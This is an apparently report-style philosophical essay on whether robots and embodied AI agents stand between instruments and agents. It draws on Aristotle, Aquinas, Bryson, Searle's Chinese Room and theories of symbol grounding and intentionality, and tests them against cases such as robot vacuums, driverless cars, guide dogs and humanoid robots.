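# Whether robots and other embodied artificial agents stand between instruments and agents

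## The question and the terms it uses

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves things in them, often including itself. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek took the word from *robota*, roughly "forced labour", for the 1920 play *R.U.R.* In the play, as Nyholm recounts in *Social Robots and Society* (2023), artificial workers staff a factory and eventually want their freedom. People still build robots to get work done, as they do hammers and washing machines. But a robot that finds its own way around a room, picks one action over another and tries again when a grasp fails behaves more like a worker than a hammer. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether such a machine is an instrument, an agent or something between the two. An instrument is something a person uses for their own ends, while an agent is a system that acts, rather than one in which things merely happen.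 If robots do fall between the two, having a body may or may not be the reason.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "robot". Nyholm notes that many decline to give one, partly because the usual definitions would include things like smartphones. Those who do offer one tend to describe a machine with a body that performs some task, using sensors to take in information and actuators (motors, grippers and other moving parts) to respond to it. Engineers increasingly prefer the term "embodied agent". In *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents*, Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026) apply it to intelligent systems that need a physical body to perceive and act in a real environment. Their definition excludes chatbots, which only take in and put out data, and pre-programmed machinery, which has a body but repeats fixed motions and cannot adapt to what happens around it.

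An embodied artificial agent is a constructed system that senses and acts on the physical world through its own body. Engineers use "agent" here as a label, which does not prove that the system is an agent in the philosophical sense. In May 2026 the Canadian AI consortium IVADO held a symposium on the confusion between these two senses. In the event's report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) describes how public and even scientific discussion shifts from the computing sense of the word to the philosophical one.

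### Five test cases

Four machines and one animal serve as test cases throughout.

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It has a sensor, an effect on the world and something one could call a goal, but hardly anybody thinks it acts. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe motion-sensitive light switches in much the same way, as having a fixed response to an outside trigger and little agency.

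A robot vacuum cleaner detects furniture and steers around it. Better models also map the room by moving around it, and check the dust from time to time to decide when to start or stop. Nyholm compares the robot's appearance to that of a hockey puck or a beetle, and in most accounts it has very little intelligence.

In a driverless car, the passenger names a destination and the car does the rest, including emergency manoeuvres that leave no time to consult a human.

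The guide dog differs from the other examples because people bred and trained it but did not manufacture it. It is included because it is clearly both useful and alive. It works in harness for its handler's ends, but it will refuse a command that would take them both into traffic, and it pursues its own ends when the harness comes off.

The last type is the humanoid robot run by a large learned model. It has a roughly human shape and takes instructions in ordinary language. A neural network trained on a large amount of data selects its actions, whereas older robots followed rules that a programmer wrote for each task.

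### What cars and humanoids could do by late 2026

Driverless cars had become ordinary transport in parts of the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was running in 14 cities by September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's figures to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. Between July and September, remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. The cars had 201 collisions in those months, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, although the company was still using them during those miles.

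Humanoids were much less dependable, but they could attempt a wider range of jobs. In September the robot maker Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work in them "without any new training", as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced. The robot had learned elsewhere to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, but the homes and objects were new to it. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that all of the 13 to 15 toys had to be put away, partly finished jobs earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a human meant failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*, from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), compares this with 9% for a version whose model had not first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour.

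A university team took a different approach in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), connecting the general-purpose model GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid with a small set of ready-made skills, such as walking to a spot, grasping an object and opening a drawer. The robot first explored a kitchen it had not been trained on, with the model choosing the viewpoints, and stored what its cameras recorded. A person then said they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight, and asked the robot to get it. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed over the medicine. Commercial services were starting too, and one company offering humanoid house-cleaning at €26 an hour had a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). However, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that another household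 humanoid, 1X's NEO, had impressive hands but lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand.

### Kind, role and degree

An ontological category is one of the basic classes of things that exist, such as objects, events or properties. The debate about robots uses the term more loosely, for the broad distinctions that people rely on in daily life, especially the one between persons and things. Social robots, built to interact with people in an interpersonal way, complicate this distinction. Nyholm writes that they seem to occupy a space between persons and things, at least as far as people's intuitive responses go.

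That qualification matters because how people respond to robots is a separate question from what robots are. For example, the psychologist Peter Kahn's hypothesis that a new category is emerging in people's minds could be true even if robots are still appliances. Nyholm uses the term "conceptual disruption" for cases where no available concept fits a thing, or where two conflicting concepts fit it about equally well. The owners who held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs may have been in that situation, but it does not follow that the dogs were a third kind of thing.

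"In between" is also ambiguous, because it may describe a kind, a role or a degree. A kind is what a thing is by its own nature, and a role is what it is in relation to others. A retired guide dog is no longer a guide, but it is still a dog. A degree is a position on a scale. Lukewarm water, for example, lies between hot and cold without being a third kind of water. So anyone who shows that robots have more of some capacity than thermostats and less than people has shown a difference of degree, and needs a further argument to establish a new kind. New kinds are sometimes recognized, as when biologists stopped classifying fungi as plants and gave them their own kingdom, rather than a place between plants and animals.

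Degrees of agency can cluster into kinds, which is roughly Chai and Railton's view. They list seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, directing effort at goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding between them, planning and monitoring a sequence of actions, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity lies on a potentially continuous scale, so every system is a point in a seven-dimensional space, and a cluster of points might correspond to a type of agent. Chai and Railton call the seven together a "functional kind", meaning that in a system that has them all, they work jointly and let it pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. The robot vacuum scores low on these scales, as does a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system but can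 swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent".

If Chai and Railton are right about the seven dimensions, the word "between" becomes hard to apply. On a single scale, one of any two different positions is higher. On seven scales, each system's profile is a list of seven numbers, and one profile is clearly below another only if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower. For many pairs, neither profile is below the other. A driverless car, for example, may well plan a route across a city better than a guide dog does, but learn far less from a single fright. Whether the car lies between the thermostat and the dog then has no answer until somebody decides how much each capacity should count, and Chai and Railton advise against ranking agents on one dimension.

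### Agents, moral agents, moral patients

Nothing so far has involved morality or consciousness, though it is easy to assume them when using the word "agent". A moral agent is an agent that can be responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. On most views, the same is true of a guide dog, which pursues goals and can be treated cruelly but is not morally responsible for what it does. This report uses "minimal agent" for an agent that pursues goals but cannot be morally responsible. Consciousness, the having of experiences, is a separate matter. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may be capable of agency in its own right, yet few people suppose that a company feels anything.

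Philosophers combine these properties in different ways. In Nyholm's survey, Luciano Floridi holds that robots can be moral agents but not moral patients. Carissa Véliz thinks they can be neither, because they have no consciousness or feelings. John Danaher argues that a robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral status deserves moral consideration, whatever goes on inside it. Vincent Müller replies that mistreating a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, just as one cannot wrong a toaster. None of these four positions settles whether a robot vacuum acts.

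At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo drew a related distinction between three kinds of agency. In Facal's summary, minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Sebo's labels do not quite match the ones above. A dog that has beliefs and desires is an intentional agent in his terms but a minimal agent in the earlier sense, because it cannot be responsible. Sebo advises asking which capacity matters for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. That seems sensible, but anyone who puts robots between instruments and agents still has to say which kind of agent they mean.

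### The argument for a category in between

The case for an intermediate category comes down to four premises.

1. Embodied artificial agents are not mere instruments, that is, instruments with no goals of their own.
2. They are not full agents either.
3. Instrument and agent are opposite ends of one order.
4. The body is what lifts these machines off the lower end.

If all four are true, robots stand between instruments and agents because they have bodies. The roboticist Tony Prescott and the philosopher Anna Strasser have each defended an intermediate category roughly like this.

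The first two premises seem right for a humanoid that fetches somebody's medicine, but by themselves they prove very little. A waterfall is neither a mere instrument nor a full agent, and nobody would place it between the two. Getting from "neither" to "between" requires premise 3, and the guide dog is a problem for that premise. The dog is an instrument because its handler uses it to get across town, and on most accounts it is also an agent because it has goals of its own. If one creature can be both at the same time, then instrument and agent are not opposites in the way that hot and cold are. The dog is admittedly not a *mere* instrument, but defending premise 3 on that ground makes "mere instrument" the lower end of the order. A robot could then leave that end while remaining an instrument in every ordinary sense.

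"Full agent" in premise 2 needs the same scrutiny. If it means a moral agent, robots may well not qualify, but neither do dogs and toddlers, so the middle ground is already familiar and needs no new category. If it means an agent of any sort, the premise is no longer obvious, and Chai and Railton would reject it even for the vacuum cleaner.

Premise 4 is meant to explain why the category should cover robots and not AI systems in general. The general-purpose model that directed the humanoid in the kitchen experiment also runs without a body. Perhaps it entered the category when the researchers connected it to legs and hands. But if it already belonged there, or still doesn't, then the body doesn't make the difference. Facal reports that participants in the IVADO symposium returned to this question repeatedly without reaching consensus. Some understood agency in purely functional terms, while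 others tied it to a material body in contact with the world.

The following sections test each premise against the five cases. Several answers are possible. Robots may be only instruments, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that people should take care to build them only as instruments. They may already be modest agents, in which case the differences worth studying are differences among agents. They may stand in between by degree, which is close to what Clémence Bergerot, who studies agency through reinforcement learning, told the symposium about current AI systems. They may be a third kind that doesn't belong on the line from instrument to agent, much as fungi turned out to be neither plants nor animals. Or their status may depend on how people relate to them, as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel hold about moral status, in which case two identical robots could differ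 in status because one went to a warehouse and the other to a family.

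## What an instrument is, and whether an agent can be one

The guide dog casts doubt on premise 3, that instrument and agent are opposite ends of one order. Philosophers were calling people instruments long before anyone built a robot, and their reasons suggest that the dog is a fairly ordinary case rather than an exception.

### Aristotle's lookout and the shuttle that weaves by itself

In *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. To steer safely, a ship's pilot needs both a rudder, which is lifeless, and a lookout, who is alive. Aristotle adds that in any craft the servant is a kind of instrument. A lookout can be an instrument and still have abilities of their own, because the pilot needs someone who can spot a rock, recognize the danger and decide to shout.

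Aristotle then imagines something close to a robot, an instrument that does its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus. If every instrument could do this, so that shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. Aristotle still counts the shuttle as an instrument, even though it has taken over a worker's job.

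In the same chapters of *Politics*, Aristotle defends slavery. He describes an enslaved person as a living possession who belongs wholly to the master, and argues that some people are suited to this by nature because they can follow reason but do not have it themselves. He adds that the use their masters make of them differs little from the use of tame animals. No such class of people exists, and the claim served to excuse a great wrong. Aristotle also confused a role with a kind of person, since law and force put people into slavery and he took their position as evidence of their nature. He comes close to admitting the mistake when he concedes that captives in an unjust war do not deserve to be slaves and that some slaves have the souls of free men.

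Enslaved people had goals of their own, and slavery wronged them partly by overriding those goals. So an agent used as an instrument is still an agent, and using one this way may be a serious wrong, though it isn't always. A lookout who freely took the job and is paid for it is still the pilot's instrument in Aristotle's sense.

### Aquinas on what a tool contributes

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave a more detailed account, in which an instrument is something that moves another thing because something else moves it. An axe has two actions. It can cut because it has a sharp edge, and it can make a couch only because a carpenter who knows how to make couches is swinging it. The carpenter and the axe each produce the whole couch, but in different ways.

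*Agir en vertu d'un autre* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2022), a review of a book on this theory, explains the problem with the example of a person who moves a stone with a stick. Saying that the stick moves the stone seems to credit it with more than a stick can do, but it would be odd to say that the stick contributes nothing. Aquinas's solution is that the person's action passes through the instrument and has an effect that the instrument could not have had by itself.

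Aquinas also distinguishes a strict sense of "instrument" from a broad one. In the strict sense, an instrument has no source of movement in itself, and so no freedom. A saw is the standard example. In the broad sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else while being moved by another, even if it also moves itself. A king's envoy is an instrument in this sense, and so is the human mind in relation to God, which Aquinas thought compatible with human freedom. *Of Use, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, a question in the *Summa Theologiae*, also treats something that moves itself as a thing that can be used. It defines using a thing as applying it to an operation, and its first example is a horse.

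Robots fit this scheme badly. Aquinas's examples of lifeless instruments, such as saws and axes, do not move themselves. A robot vacuum isn't alive either, but its motors and steering program give it the sort of inner source of movement that the strict sense rules out. A follower of Aquinas could reply that the vacuum is only an arrangement of parts that somebody else set going, and that real self-movement requires a nature of one's own, such as a dog has. That may be right, but then whether robots are instruments in the strict sense depends on whether their movements are really their own, which is much the same question as whether they are agents.

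### Checking a learning robot against the definition

The Oxford theologian Andrew Davison has applied Aquinas's account to machine learning. In *Tools are for the worker*, Davison (2024) defines an instrument partly as something that acts only because an agent moves it. In *AI meets theology*, a Christ Church, Oxford interview, he says more bluntly that instruments "don't act; we act with them", though he grants that a chisel does in a sense produce the statue.

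It is unclear whether the definition covers the humanoid that fetched somebody's medicine, because "moves" can be read loosely or strictly. In a loose sense, the person who asked for the medicine moved the robot to act. But in that sense a handler's command also moves a guide dog and a customer's order moves a cook, so the definition fits agents of every sort. If "moves" means guiding the thing throughout the action, as a hand guides a chisel, then nobody moved the robot's arm to the drawer, and even a robot vacuum would fall outside the definition.

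Davison (2025), in *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, describes other features of tools that Aquinas noticed. Tools let people do what they otherwise could not, play a real part in the result, and leave a trace of their own nature on it. A robot that learns has all three features. The trace can be very large, as when training on human behaviour made Figure's humanoid much better at housework.

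Davison next argues that the sculptor carves the statue, and that it would be strange to credit the chisel and forget Michelangelo. This comparison works less well for the humanoid, because nobody directs its towel folding as Michelangelo directed the carving. He knew what the statue should look like and guided every stroke. The homeowner wants the towels folded but guides nothing, and the engineers who trained the robot have never seen the towels. Most people would say that the robot folded them, though this proves little, since people also say that the dishwasher washed the plates.

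Finally, a tool exists for the sake of its user, not the other way around. This seems true of a robot, provided that nothing can be good or bad for the robot itself. It is only partly true of a guide dog. The dog works for its handler, but the handler owes it food, rest and kindness even on days when it is no use.

### Two dimensions instead of one line

The clearest alternative to premise 3 comes from design research. *Shift and Blend* (Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues, 2020) classifies objects by how far people experience them as serving the intentions of others and, separately, by how far they seem to have intentions of their own. An object that does neither is a thing, one that only serves others' intentions is a tool, one that only seems to have its own is an agent, and one that does both is a partner. The paper calls this a "tool-agent spectrum", which is a slightly unfortunate name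 because moving towards one end of a spectrum means moving away from the other, which would leave no room for partners.

They tried the scheme on guide dogs and on BagSight, a leather backpack that works as a very simple artificial counterpart. BagSight has two distance sensors, a light sensor and a motor that pulls on its straps, so it shifts on the wearer's back. Its program moves it away from obstacles and towards light.

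To study guide dogs, the researchers interviewed six visually impaired people and one professional trainer for 30 to 60 minutes each. To study BagSight, they recruited 16 master's students, none of them visually impaired, and interviewed each for about half an hour in total. The students first explored the backpack and then wore it with their eyes closed. In the last two of the four sessions, they wore blindfolds and tried to reach a light while the sound of fireworks suggested a party somewhere. The sound came from the same place as the light in the third session and from a different place in the fourth, so that the backpack might seem to have its own plans.

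People described the guide dogs in all three ways. One owner called the dog an extra sense organ and an instrument that walks two steps ahead. Another owner's dog knew of a garden where it could find bread, and shouting would not bring it back until it had eaten. The trainer described a partnership in which the dog leads physically and the person leads mentally. The dog learns how tall and wide its handler is and leaves room for both of them. If the handler tries to cross a road at a dangerous moment, the dog stays where it is.

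These reports count against premise 3 because the dog is a good instrument at the kerb by virtue of exercising its own judgement. It isn't just useful on some occasions and wilful on others. A dog that obeyed every command would be worse at getting the handler across town alive. Rozendaal and colleagues also suggest that a partner can come to feel like a tool again when the two are so well attuned that they move as one. If instrument and agent were opposites, a dog could become more of a tool only by becoming less of an agent.

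The results for BagSight were weaker. Students called it an obstacle detector and "sort of like your eyes", and some said that it was afraid of obstacles or felt confident in the light. A few called it a buddy or talked about partnering up with it, but the researchers found these accounts less clear than the dog owners', and students expressed hardly any affection for it. One student, in the session where light and sound coincided, reported that the backpack "wanted to go to the fireworks". The backpack had no microphone and its program responded only to light and obstacles, so this case shows that people can credit a device with an intention it could not have had.

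For that reason the interviews cannot show what guide dogs or backpacks *are*. The grid classifies how people experience objects, and the evidence comes from a small number of people, with engineers or designers making up most of the students. But we can also ask the two questions about the objects themselves, by replacing "seems to have intentions" with "has goals". This gives the following results for the five test cases.

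| Case | Serves someone's ends? | Has goals of its own? | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, on most views | Tool |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Disputed | Tool or partner |
| Driverless car | Yes, the passenger's or the company's | Disputed | Tool or partner |
| Guide dog in harness | Yes | Yes | Partner |
| Guide dog eating bread in a garden | No | Yes | Agent |
| Humanoid with a learned model | Yes | Disputed | Tool or partner |

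The middle column is uncontroversial for every machine, since even an empty robotaxi serves the company. The disagreement is only about whether the machines have goals, and settling it either way would not change how useful they are. If a robot vacuum does have goals, it is both an instrument and an agent, so it does not stand between the two.

### Whether robots are instruments by nature

This conclusion treats "instrument" as the name of a role. Someone might accept that for dogs and lookouts but object that a robot exists only because somebody wanted a job done, so perhaps being an instrument is part of what a robot is, and "instrument" names a kind of thing rather than a role.

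Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), uses the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of tools to show that even a hammer is a tool only because of how it fits in with other things. Hammers drive nails, nails join boards, boards form walls, and walls keep out the weather. A hammer's shape and weight don't make it a tool, since a flower has both. Nor does its actual use, since a new hammer is already a hammer before anyone uses it, and people also open beer bottles with hammers. If builders printed everything and gave up nails, hammers would stop being tools for building, even though the hammers themselves hadn't changed.

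Even if manufacture does make robots instruments by nature, it doesn't follow that they aren't agents. Breeders and trainers produce guide dogs for a job too, and nobody concludes that the dogs have no goals. What a thing is for doesn't determine whether it pursues goals, even when the same people are responsible for both.

Holtgrave accepts that a labourer on a building site may be both an agent and a tool, but thinks that calling AI an agent usually adds nothing. In Holtgrave's example, a painter buys a robot that paints to order. The robot does simple lines well but gets complicated pictures wrong, so the painter learns to give better instructions, until the results are as intended. Two visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the picture. The painter disagrees and regards the robot as another way of putting paint on canvas, like a brush. Holtgrave argues that the visitors would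 agree with the painter if they knew how to work the robot, and that they talk about its agency because they don't understand the tool. Similarly, if someone burns their hair by drying it with a toaster, the accident is not evidence that the toaster wants anything.

Holtgrave is right that surprising behaviour is poor evidence of agency. Dice are unpredictable, but a person who throws them on purpose is still the only agent involved. When a humanoid robot drops a cup or enters the wrong room, a badly worded instruction or a faulty sensor may fully explain it.

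But the argument doesn't show that a well-understood machine is not an agent. The woman whose dog went after bread knew her dog and knew the garden, and the dog still would not come. More knowledge would have helped her avoid that garden, but it wouldn't have made eating the bread *her* action. Holtgrave makes an exception for human labourers, because an employer's lack of know-how cannot explain their failures, and the dog seems to deserve the same exception. Whether the robot-painter deserves it too depends on what goes on inside the robot, not on its owner's skill. Holtgrave assumes from the start that AI may be an agent in some coherent sense, and asks only whether describing it that way is worthwhile when a human agent is already there to explain the result. That is a reasonable question about how to describe AI, but premise 3 is a claim about what robots are.

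### Bryson's servants

Joanna Bryson is probably the best-known defender of the view that robots are instruments. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson 2010) argues that people should build, sell and legally classify robots as servants that they own. Bryson meant the title to imply that robots are not people, and assumed everyone agreed that humans cannot be slaves, as *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson 2015) explains. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, Bryson regrets the word "slaves" because many listeners took it to mean that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly anyway.

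In the chapter, Bryson worries mainly about harm to people. Time and affection spent on a robot are no longer available for friends and family, and institutions may use machines to escape blame. Bryson's example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well enough until an early Sunday train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologize or call a taxi to the airport. The same evasion would be far more serious with armed robots. Bryson wants operators and manufacturers to be held responsible for a robot's actions, as they are for any other tool.

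New Oxford Review's *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* raises the opposite worry, that describing AI as just a tool lets companies avoid moral judgement about the effects of their products. Both worries seem justified, since a company can try to avoid blame by saying "the robot decided" or "we only make the tool", but neither worry shows which description is true.

Bryson's argument about what robots are rests on where their goals come from. People design and own robots and choose their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. Bryson concludes, "All their goals are derived from us". Yet in the same chapter Bryson grants that an autonomous robot has "its own internal motivational structure", and calls a robot "an agent, an actor". By that Bryson means any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, including a digital assistant that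 only listens and talks. Bryson therefore accepts that robots act, but denies that they are persons, that they bear responsibility and that anyone owes them anything.

That combination is consistent, and it fits the partner cell of the grid rather well. It also means that Bryson cannot be cited in support of premise 3, because the robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves* are both instruments and agents. The origin of a goal also does not settle whose goal it is now. A guide dog avoids traffic because trainers taught it to, but the dog is still the one avoiding the traffic. Bryson could reply that the dog also has needs that no trainer gave it, whereas a robot has only what its makers put in. This difference is real and may turn out to be the important one, but it concerns how the dog and the robot came to have goals.

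Much of Bryson's case is advice to builders. They should back up a robot's memories continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates to save a person rather than the robot from a burning building. They should also avoid making it look human where they can, advice that the makers of today's humanoids have not followed. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson says that it is for people to decide the place of AI in society, and that they will not discover it by examining the machines. But people cannot choose to build only robots that nobody has duties towards unless some designs would create such duties and others would not, and which designs would create them is a fact about the designs.

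Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, imagines robots about as intelligent as humans and defends designing them to *want* to serve human ends. Critics reply that the same argument would make it acceptable to engineer human beings who enjoy servitude, which many readers will find hard to accept. The dispute is about whether making such servants would be right, and neither side needs to assume that a robot would have to stop being an agent in order to serve.

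### What the word "mere" adds

Defenders of premise 3 have a good reply. They can grant that people use other people and dogs, and add that someone who calls a hammer "just a tool" means there is nothing more to it than its use. If the lower end of the order is for *mere* instruments, the guide dog is no longer a counterexample.

The reply works, but it changes what the order measures. A hammer and a pebble that nobody has ever picked up both lack goals, so they share the bottom place in the revised order, although only the hammer is an instrument. A thing's position now depends only on how much agency it has, regardless of its usefulness. "Between instrument and agent" then becomes a misleading way of saying "with some agency, but less than full agency".

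Where robots stand on that order depends heavily on what agency requires. The Oxford Internet Institute traces the idea of AI as a tool to a demanding view, on which agents act with forethought and intentionality, regulate their own conduct and reflect on themselves, and machines cannot yet do these things. Guide dogs and toddlers would presumably also fall short, at least on self-reflection. Chai and Railton require much less and include even the robot vacuum.

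Either way, the whole argument now depends on the disputed column of the table. A thermostat has a setting, but the person who turned the dial chose it, and the device works the same way whether it is set to 10 degrees or 20. Anyone who claims that a robot vacuum is different has to explain what makes a goal the machine's own, and whether any of its internal states represent the dust at all.

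## Intentionality: whether a robot's inner states are about anything

A robot vacuum can have a goal of its own only if something inside it stands for a cleaner floor. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", though it has little to do with doing things on purpose. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines it as the feature by which certain mental states are about objects and states of affairs in the world. The belief that it is raining has this feature, unlike anxiety about nothing in particular.

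Philosophers usually explain action by an agent's beliefs and desires, which are about things, so the question of intentionality comes before the question of agency. Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants her medicine and believes it is in the drawer. Her desire and her belief are both about the medicine, and together they explain why she walked. If somebody pushes her through the kitchen door, she ends up in the same place without having acted. Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* that, on this standard view, agents act for reasons, and a system that understands nothing cannot have any. The humanoid that fetched somebody's medicine also went to a drawer and opened it, but whether it went there *for* the medicine depends on whether any of its inner states were about medicine.

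Wong notes that this requirement may be avoidable, since primitive actions may need neither reasons nor a mind. But even Chai and Railton, who set a low standard for agency, include representing the environment among their seven capacities.

### Original and derived intentionality

A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it as a reminder to buy milk. If ants left marks of the same shape in the sand, the marks would not be about anything until a person read them. The list has derived intentionality, which comes from its makers or users. The shopper's wish for milk is about milk without anyone having to interpret it, so its intentionality is original.

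A computer's states seem to have meaning only by convention, like the words on a shopping list. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* gives the example of a set of switches in the state 1010110. This can represent the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey, depending on the convention, and nothing in the switches determines which. A robot vacuum stores its map of the living room in switches like these, so the map may represent the room only for the engineers.

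### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument began with a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could do the same. Some AI researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

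Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story," another "questions," and the symbols he hands back "answers."

1. Searle runs the program, because he does everything with the symbols that a computer would do.
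2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
5. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle draws the same conclusion about intentionality in general. He argues that a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, and that whatever its symbols seem to be about comes from the people who write and use it. He still believes that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He also credits dogs with intentional states, partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as people.

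Critics mostly attack the inference that the computer doesn't understand Chinese because Searle doesn't. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him. He argues that since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, no part of him could.

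The Chinese Room may well show that Searle would not understand Chinese, but it doesn't show that no state in the system is about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges in the scene, although the neurons understand nothing about edges. The person may not know these neurons exist, so a part of somebody can represent something without that person knowing what it represents.

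### Adding cameras and limbs

According to the "robot reply", which Searle attributes to researchers at Yale, Schank's program had never had any contact with hamburgers, but the computer would have genuine understanding if it sat inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs.

Searle points out that this gives up the original claim, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes. He sees nothing through the camera and has no intention of moving the robot's arm. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program.

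Searle's answer assumes that if the robot's symbols were about things, the man inside would know it. Nobody requires a guide dog's neurons to know that their signals come from an eye before accepting that the dog's states are about things. If a state is about something because of how it relates to the world, the man's ignorance need not destroy that relation. But Searle's answer does succeed against the view that adding a camera is enough. A camera sends the computer strings of ones and zeros, which are no more obviously about sofas than strings from a keyboard are.

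### What sensors are supposed to supply

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's worry into a problem engineers could work on. He compares a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which defines words by other words without ever connecting them to things. The symbol grounding problem is how a program's symbols could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings that depend on those in people's heads.

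Harnad's solution works in stages, starting with the robot's sensors. A horse casts a pattern on the robot's camera, and the robot keeps a copy that preserves the pattern's shape. By comparing such copies, it can tell whether two views differ and by how much. It cannot yet recognize a horse, because horses cast endlessly many patterns and some of them look much like a donkey's. To recognize one, it needs a detector that has learned which features distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested using neural networks for this, and today's robots do. The robot can then attach the name "horse" to whatever sets off the detector. If it also has a detector for "stripes", it can combine the two names into "zebra" and pick out a zebra the first time it sees one.

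A camera alone does very little to make a robot's inner states about anything. Harnad says that stored sensory copies of horses no more mean horses than the image in an ordinary camera does, and that even a horse detector's output is just a label until it can combine with other labels into statements. A robot vacuum that only sorts its surroundings into obstacles and free floor would not meet this standard, but a humanoid that can find "the medicine in the drawer" comes much closer.

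Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's account links one representation to another, the word "horse" to a sensory state, without explaining what makes the sensory state about horses. They call this link sensorimotor grounding and argue that the problem requires referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing itself. The objection is a little unfair to Harnad, who did say that the detector's connection to horses is causal and comes from a history of interacting with them. But he left it to others to explain how causation and history produce meaning.

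### Dretske on what a state has learned to indicate

Fred Dretske's explanation starts from natural signs. Smoke indicates fire and tree rings indicate age, whether or not anyone is there to interpret them. Beliefs, unlike these signs, can be false. Dretske thought that functions make error possible, because something with a job can fail to do it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, but its intentionality is derived because a designer gave it the job of indicating the temperature. In contrast, Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, describes a belief as a structure, presumably in the brain, that has acquired an information-carrying role through learning.

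A guide dog's training shows how this might happen. When there is a kerb ahead, some pattern of activity occurs in the young dog's brain. Sometimes the dog also stops, and the trainer rewards it. Learning then connects the pattern to stopping because the pattern coincided with kerbs. From then on the pattern has the function of indicating kerbs, although nobody assigned it that function or knows which neurons are involved. If the pattern later occurs at a painted line, the dog has mistaken the line for a kerb. Patrick Butlin has since drawn on Dretske's idea in an account of artificial agency.

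The main objection is that Dretske has not explained the mistake. If painted lines would also have set off the pattern during training, then it only ever indicated "kerb or painted line", and a dog that stops at a line is getting it right. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to derive representation from correlation and function fails, but that the failure points towards a better theory.

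One way to repair the account is to ask why the training worked instead of requiring a perfect correlation. Stopping paid off because there were kerbs, not because there were lines, so the pattern's function is to indicate kerbs. Biologists can likewise say that a heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a version of this account in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information.

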